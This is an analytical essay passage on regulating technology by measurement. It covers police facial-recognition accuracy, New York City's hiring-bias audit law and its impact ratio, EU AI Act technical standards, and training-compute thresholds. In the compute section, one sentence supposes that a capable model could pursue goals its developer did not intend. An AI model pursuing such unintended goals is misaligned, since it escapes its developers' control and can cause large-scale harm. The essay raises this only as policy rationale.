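Accuracy tests measure how well the software works. In a 2018 essay, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called the effort to solve bias in AI a "seductive diversion". If a system fails on Black women, engineers can retrain it on more photos of them, but that also makes it better at surveilling them. Whether anyone should build the system gets less attention because it isn't an engineering question. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) puts the case more bluntly. It was written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group that considers the technology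 too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate.

Live facial recognition is a good test of this objection because its measured accuracy is already high. Cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Those alerts led to 962 arrests. Only 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned produced a false alert, but about one alert in 200 was wrong, and the second rate matters more to the person an officer stops. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says officers held him for 30 minutes after a false match, and he took the force to court.

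An accurate system can also be of little use. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The technology produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. In Croydon, south London, a pilot with fixed cameras led to 173 arrests, and the police reported a 10.5 percent fall in crime from the year before. But a before-and-after comparison for one area can't show how much of that fall the cameras caused. Neither result establishes how much surveillance of innocent people an arrest justifies.

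Better software would not change whom officers choose to scan, either. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of the people officers scanned with smartphones in 2025, compared with about 7 percent of the local population and 11 percent of arrests. The numbers are small (257 adults and 14 children), but the National Physical Laboratory's own modeling also showed that the mix of people the police search for can affect the balance of false matches more than bias in the algorithm does.

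The critics are right that an accuracy test cannot settle whether to use the technology, but their claim that testing diverts people from that question is less convincing. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft refused to sell to US police departments without a national law. The protests probably explain the timing, but the audits had given campaigners evidence that these companies' products were flawed. Microsoft later decided to withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

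Courts and regulators have also considered both questions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased and its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, partly because it had never checked the accuracy of a system that falsely flagged customers as shoplifters. More recently, Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

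These decisions have a weakness that Abebe and colleagues identified, because an objection based on errors loses its force once somebody fixes the errors. The British government is now promising to fix them. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, announced a replacement for the Cognitec algorithm and mandatory independent tests for bias. The plan also includes a law limiting live use to places where officers believe wanted people could be present, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. These measures go somewhat beyond accuracy, though the plan assumes that the police will keep using the technology. The government had already invested £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras.

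The Home Office had expected the replacement to be in operation in 2026 but now says forces can have it from 2027. It describes the new algorithm as "without bias", but in its December 2025 summary it said only that the police could use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. The old software also had such settings, and the police gave up a stricter threshold within weeks because it produced too few leads. In its announcement, the Home Office did not say who would choose the new algorithm's threshold.

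## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to pay for a bias audit of their hiring software and publish the results. The audit is comparable to the test of facial analysis software that Buolamwini and Gebru ran on their own initiative. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Critics think it reduces discrimination to a single ratio. Defenders blame its poor results on employers' freedom to decide whether it applies to them, and on an agency that barely enforced it.

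### What the law requires

The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. Every year, an independent auditor must test the tool for bias, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

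Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software whose score, ranking or recommendation is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached another way. Two companies can therefore use the same program while only one needs an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyze a candidate's voice and body language. If the company says that a couple of other factors matter equally, it is exempt, and outsiders would struggle to discover that its managers mostly follow the AI.

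### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software recommends 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. If a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

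A ratio of 0.75 would fall short of the federal four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

With small groups, the ratio can depend on a single person. In another of the department's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rules therefore let the auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate.

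The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling helps companies with too few applicants for a meaningful test, but it can hide what happens at any one employer, as in this invented example.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
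|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 250 of 500 | 230 of 500 | 0.92 |

Employer A can post the ratio of 0.92. Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer selects 60 percent of its male applicants and 60 percent of its female applicants, while another selects 20 percent of each. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the second, the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.54.

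*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) documents the first of these problems in real data. The study covers about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the software compared their play with that of people already doing the job. Overall, it recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among individual positions with enough data, 17.6 percent had both a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Correcting for the gaps expected by chance in hundreds of tests reduces that figure to 10.6 percent. The estimate is also uncertain because only 40 percent of applicants stated their race. Federal guidelines assess discrimination job by job, but the city's rules do not require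 separate figures for each job.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a similar problem at a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered with the agency and 49.8 percent of those hired, but the paper found shortlisting ratios of only 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. Its claim that a New York audit would have found nothing wrong is too strong, because the city's rules count everyone a tool moves to the next stage. An audit of shortlisting software would therefore have to examine the shortlist, although it could still combine jobs with different salaries and hours.

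### Whose errors count

More detailed data would not settle which measure an auditor should calculate. The impact ratio compares how often the software selects applicants from each group, whether or not they could do the job well. Other definitions of fairness compare the software's mistakes across groups. As in the COMPAS dispute, these definitions conflict when the groups have different base rates, which here are the shares of applicants who could do the job well.

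Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 could do the job well. In group B only 25 could, perhaps because fewer of them had access to training.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Recommended by the software | 50 | 25 |
| Suitable and recommended | 40 | 20 |
| Suitable but rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 10 | 5 |
| Share of unsuitable applicants recommended | 20 percent | 7 percent |

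In each group, 80 percent of the recommendations are correct and 80 percent of the suitable applicants are recommended, but the software recommends different shares of the unsuitable applicants, as in the COMPAS example. The impact ratio adds another conflict, because Group B's ratio is only 0.5 and would still be 0.5 if the software were perfect and recommended exactly the 50 and the 25 suitable people.

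The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 why better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $v$ the share of recommended applicants who are suitable, and $d$ the share of suitable applicants whom the software recommends. The share of unsuitable applicants it recommends, here the false-positive rate, is then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times d$$

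For group A, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent. For group B, the first term is one third, so the result is about 7 percent. If $v$ and $d$ are equal across groups but $p$ differs, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the software never recommends an unsuitable person or recommends nobody at all. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in the same year.

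An employer that wants a ratio of 0.8 in this example has to accept other mistakes. It could recommend 40 people from group B, but at least 15 of them would be unsuitable. Or it could recommend only 31 people from group A and reject at least 19 who could do the job. The first policy mostly harms the employer, and the second harms good applicants from group A. If the employer changes nothing, group B gets half as many recommendations as group A. Choosing a metric therefore means deciding whom to protect from errors, and the city made that decision when it required the impact ratio.

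A good argument for using the impact ratio is that it requires no judgment about applicants' suitability. Employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so any estimate of suitability needs a proxy, such as resemblance to current staff. If a company has mostly hired men, that proxy may make men look more suitable than they are.

The audit covers only a small part of discrimination law. In a federal case, the argument usually starts with a low ratio, and the employer can defend its test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Local Law 144 requires only the ratio calculation, and only for sex, race and ethnicity. Consumer Reports describes a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A New York bias audit would not have to compare applicants by age.

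*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude certain periods from the data if they disclose this. The rules bar auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer still chooses the auditor.

### What employers published

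In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how the law worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of mostly companies that hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers to correct any errors.

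The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned toward professional jobs, and they could not see notices that employers sent only to people who had applied. But these limits are unlikely to explain why the students found so few audits, because the law requires employers to post audits publicly.

The count does not show how many employers broke the law. A company without a posted audit may use no such software, may have decided its software falls outside the law's definition, or may be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

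The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report showing two ratios below 0.8, but they could not establish why. Pooling may also explain some of the high ratios, since several employers posted the same report as their vendor.

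An employer with a bad audit result has a strong reason to keep it private. The fine for a single violation, at $1,500 a day, is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost far more. Federal agencies have been less of a threat since April 2025, when President Trump told them to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

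Even the published audits were of little use to applicants. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without finding anything, and none of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports also omitted a fifth of the impact ratios under the 2 percent rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups. A job seeker who understood a low ratio would still not know whether the company's human recruiters were fairer, because nobody has to audit them.

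Publication remained rare after the first few months. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. In one call, 311 advised the caller to complain to the employer supposedly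 breaking the law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. All 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so the department's method could not catch an employer that had posted nothing.

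In its response, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, and it promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. The department cited a lack of resources. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt write that the law does allow proactive enforcement.

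Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. Its commissioner since early 2026, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report in a newspaper for city workers, describes Levine's AI strategy as focused on enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Better staffing should help with lost complaints and careless reviews, but employers will still be the first to decide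 whether their software is covered.

### A bad measure or a badly enforced law

Critics say the audits substitute a narrow number for the much broader question of whether an employer discriminates. Illinois has tried to regulate discrimination more directly. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law does not require an annual ratio, but applicants who sue will still have to show the effect, probably by comparing selection rates much as New York's audits do. Connecticut has moved further from measurement with a law, effective October 2027, that requires written notices instead of bias audits, although courts may consider an employer's own anti-bias testing. Applicants there will often learn that software helped assess them without getting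 any figures on how it treats different groups.

Defenders of New York's approach blame the law's exemptions and its enforcement. They can also argue that outsiders discovered these failures because the law required employers to post their audits. The Cornell students could count the employers that had done so, and the Comptroller's staff could compare the posted audits with the rules. Neither group would have had much to examine if the law had required only a confidential internal review.

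The defenders are right about enforcement, but publishing the audits did much less to expose the weaknesses of the ratio itself. Readers cannot tell from a pooled figure of 0.92 that one employer's ratio was 0.60. Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities between positions because pymetrics gave them its records under an agreement that did not let the company block their findings.

*Null Compliance* recommends covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the results, and collecting all the audits in one public database. These changes would address employers' discretion. The paper also suggests setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would give the city a standard to enforce, but it would also give employers the incentive that Abebe and colleagues describe, to reach the required ratio and overlook other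 discrimination. Separate figures for each employer and type of job would reveal more than a minimum ratio, at least where there are enough applicants to calculate a stable figure. Employers that contribute to a pooled audit already provide the necessary data.

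## European technical standards for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act is much broader and less detailed than New York's rules, in which the city council set a formula for bias but no passing score. The Act requires companies to manage risks, use suitable data and keep people in control of their systems, but it leaves the specifics to technical standards that private organizations write. Critics say this lets a committee full of company employees make decisions about fundamental rights. Defenders answer that companies need precise instructions, that anyone may comment on a draft, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, checks the final standards. Most of the standards were not ready in time, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that depend on them.

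### From a legal duty to a standard

Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. General-purpose models and the labeling of AI-generated content have separate rules and codes of practice. The Act's approach to high-risk systems is similar to the one the EU has used for many products since 1985, in which the law states "essential requirements" and standards supply the technical details. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

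1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for the standards it needs. It first did so for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and it revised the request in 2025.
2. A committee writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations made up of national standards bodies, had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021. Experts in its working groups try to reach consensus on a text.
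3. The draft goes out for public comment. People can respond even if they don't belong to their national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. If it approves, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
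5. A company that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity". The authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A standard that has passed the fourth step is called a harmonised standard. For most high-risk systems, the company itself then checks whether it has complied. National authorities can intervene later, even against a compliant system, if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

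For physical products, this process often produces a numerical limit that a laboratory can test. Under the European toy standard, for example, a flame may spread across the surface of a soft toy at no more than 30 millimeters per second, which a laboratory can check by burning a sample.

### When a remaining risk is "acceptable"

Article 9 of the Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment.

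Suppose a company sells software that scores recorded job interviews. It must first identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It finds that the software wrongly rejects 12 percent of suitable applicants who stammer, compared with 4 percent of other suitable applicants. The company must reduce this risk through better design, as far as is technically feasible, so it retrains the software and gets the figure down to 7 percent. It must also tell employers about the remaining problem. Somebody then has to decide whether 7 percent is acceptable.

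The Act contains no figure for this. It requires companies to test their systems against thresholds set in advance, but these only have to be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, so the company initially decides what they should be.

A standard could in principle supply the missing figure, but the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes that difficult. The Commission says a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but should also avoid interpreting the law. Setting a ceiling of 5 percent would mean interpreting "acceptable", while omitting a ceiling would leave the company to choose one. The easiest solution is to standardize the procedure, so that a company must set a limit, measure against it and document the result. ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, takes a similar approach and has manufacturers set their own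 criteria.

If the AI standard did the same, one company could set a limit of 5 percent and another 10 percent. The interview software, at 7 percent, would fail at the first company and pass at the second, although both had followed the standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the chair of JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. His comments appeared in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the legal and political questions that the requirements raise.

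The Commission has settled whose risk counts. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, defines risk as risk to the organization. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because the Act is about risks to people. The interview company would therefore have trouble defending its 7 percent on the basis of its own revenue, but the ruling does not establish whether 7 percent is low enough.

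### Who sits on the committee

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the displacement objection in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. They argued that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would in practice write the rules, and that companies would quietly assess themselves against them. Under product safety law, engineers already dealt with questions such as how fast a toy burns, but the AI proposal also left them to judge matters such as how much discrimination to tolerate, which legislatures and courts usually decide.

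Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who was answering those questions. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the affiliations of JTC 21's members, so the group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38 percent |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17 percent |
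| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16 percent |
| Civil society | 13 | 9 percent |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20 percent |

Corporations and consultancies account for 78 of the 143 people the group identified, or 55 percent, but that figure is quite uncertain. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 were really members, their true share could be between 39 and 68 percent. The group sees no reason to think its method favored one kind of member, but consultants have an obvious reason to advertise this work on LinkedIn, so they may be overcounted.

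The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cites a different count, from a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people responded or how they described themselves. The two counts may be compatible. If seven of the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample called themselves independent, the non-corporate side would have a majority of 72 to 71. The Commission had told the group in January 2025 that industry was still the majority.

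The count gives less support to the group's further claim that the largest technology companies dominate. About 13 of the 54 corporate members, just under a quarter, worked for American corporations, the same number as came from civil society. The evidence for dominance comes mainly from interviews. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, then realizing that they all had the same line manager. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, while a small one can usually afford to join only its own. These accounts are plausible and fairly consistent, but many of the speakers are anonymous and several represent groups that compete with industry for influence.

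The membership of the national committees is better evidence, because the national bodies hold the votes and some of them publish their committees' membership. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In the UK, which still takes part in European standardization, two of 89 came from civil society. By the group's count, civil society made up 4 percent of the French committee. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the national body's agreed position.

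### The replies

Defenders point out that harmonised standards are voluntary and that a company can show in some other way that its system complies. But it must then do so without the presumption of conformity, so most companies will probably follow the standard. Companies may protect people better than the standard requires, but the people affected by the system have no say in whether they do.

A second reply is that civil society takes part. EU law gives four organizations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, a recognized role in standardization, and all four follow JTC 21's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk management standard, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness. The consumer organization ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to the first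 finished standard "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

These organizations can influence a draft but cannot vote on it. The EU gives them a total of about €4.2 million a year, including €366,000 for ETUC, which has to cover their work on standards in every field. A member of another non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents alone had taken nine months. Such participation can catch a bad clause, but it is a poor substitute for a decision by officials the public can vote out.

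The Commission's power over the outcome is a stronger answer. It can refuse to cite a standard, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it is willing to resist an industry favorite. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. National governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission cites it, although the Commission then decides what to do.

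The Commission says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements. Where the law requires only that a risk be "acceptable", a standard that lets companies choose their own limits may well pass. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want it to use common specifications in place of standards that attract serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The choice would then be made by the Commission, which answers at least indirectly to elected governments and the Parliament.

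Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not made the standards process open and accountable enough. In her decision of November 25, 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of standards was meaningful. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The decision does not settle whether a law should have sent these questions to private bodies.

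Outsiders can still see little of how the standards are written. Participants need permission to reveal who else attended a meeting. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards already cited in the Official Journal. It refuses to release drafts and minutes, partly to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejects conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that make AI. That is a reasonable argument for letting those companies take part, but not for withholding their names from the public.

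The last reply is that vague duties favor large companies. A corporation can pay lawyers to argue about what "acceptable" means, while a start-up with ten employees would rather have instructions. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* asks for standards that support a level playing field, especially for small companies. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, a critic of the process, agrees that putting every technical detail in the law would make it even more complex. The argument for standards is convincing for details such as what a system should log. It is weaker for acceptable risk, because a standard that prescribes only a procedure leaves the start-up just as uncertain and adds paperwork. Large companies also have an advantage in drafting the standards. Kris Shrishak, a researcher who took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies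 submit their internal policies as a starting point because a standard close to those policies is easier for them to meet.

### One finished standard and a postponement

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, and the high-risk duties were due to start applying on August 2, 2026. A dispute over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work, as Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. A new timetable strictly limited the time for resolving comments. This may have been necessary, but it left less time to work through objections from groups with few staff.

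The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, came three weeks before the original deadline. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It describes how a company should organize and maintain its procedures for complying with the Act. These include a procedure for managing risk, but having one does not make any particular risk acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite, the rest of which was still to come.

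JTC 21 had approved two earlier documents, on data governance and on reducing unwanted bias. But *Standardised bias*, an article in Internet Policy Review, notes that neither is a standard. Following them therefore brings no presumption of conformity.

By the time EN 18286 took effect, the European Union had postponed the duties for high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, have until December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws has until August 2, 2028, a one-year delay.

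The postponement also means the rules will cover fewer systems. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling interview software in early 2027 would have had to comply from the first day under the old timetable, but now it may not have to comply until it significantly redesigns the product.

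### Too much technical work or too few people

Much of the evidence suggests that the delay has ordinary causes, though critics could treat it as proof that the EU had asked engineers for something engineering cannot provide. The Commission requested the standards before legislators had agreed on the law, then revised the request about a year before the deadline. Participants usually pay their own travel costs. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote anything. The Omnibus also cites governments' lateness in setting up their national authorities and assessment systems, which has nothing to do with the difficulty of measuring fairness.

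The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to classify. It was about whether a company may weigh its own interests against other people's rights, but it took the form of a technical disagreement about which document to start from. More staff might have resolved the technical disagreement sooner, but the Act should have answered the question about rights clearly enough that a drafting committee did not need to argue about it.

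On balance, the delay mainly shows poor planning and a shortage of people. The word "acceptable" is better evidence that the law relied too much on technical work, because it would have caused the same trouble even if every standard had arrived on time. More money could produce better methods for testing accuracy, security and bias. The interview company could then establish more precisely that its software wrongly rejects 7 percent of suitable applicants who stammer, but it still would not know whether it may sell the software.

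An error rate that is tolerable in an exam-marking system might be disastrous in a medical device, so a single legal limit for all uses would not have worked. Legislators could have set limits for the most sensitive uses, or told the Commission to do so, and left the test methods to JTC 21. For other uses, they could have required companies to publish the limits they chose, so that applicants, unions and regulators could dispute them.

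The Omnibus did not address the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the changes as mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to gain time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of companies, but the point about time also holds for critics who think it demands too little. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible. The final law fixed the dates instead. If the risk management standard is late again, companies will have to judge what is acceptable without even an agreed procedure.

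## Training-compute thresholds in law

The AI Act sets a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, though it gives no figure for acceptable risk in high-risk systems. Developers face stricter rules if training a model takes more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. Critics object that nobody has justified either number and that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Defenders reply that a threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look. Critics gained strong evidence in December 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

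### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers wanted to identify models that might cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone hack critical infrastructure, before anyone could use them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why training compute seemed to suit this purpose. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of its errors when it predicts text. A model with a lower loss tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. These correlations are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

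The practical advantages of a compute threshold are clearer. Large training runs are expensive, so developers estimate the compute before they start. A company that rents out computers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Developers trying to escape regulation might be able to lower a model's score on a benchmark without making the model less useful, but if they cut the compute and keep the same methods, they get a worse model. Finally, small developers fall below the threshold because reaching it is so expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff.

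The standard estimate of training compute needs only two numbers:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

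$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

The training compute for Meta's model was almost four times the European threshold but 38 percent of the American one. Meta would have crossed the American threshold by training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

The formula works less well for training that comes after pretraining, the main training run. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers reward the model for good answers, and generating all the attempts also takes compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone, because later training usually added only about 1 percent to a general-purpose model's total.

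### The lines in force

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
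| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; larger companies also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Enacted in December 2025 |

Legislators rather than engineers set the European threshold. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, the Parliament and the national governments added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal. The objection about displacement is therefore weaker here than it was for the standards for high-risk systems.

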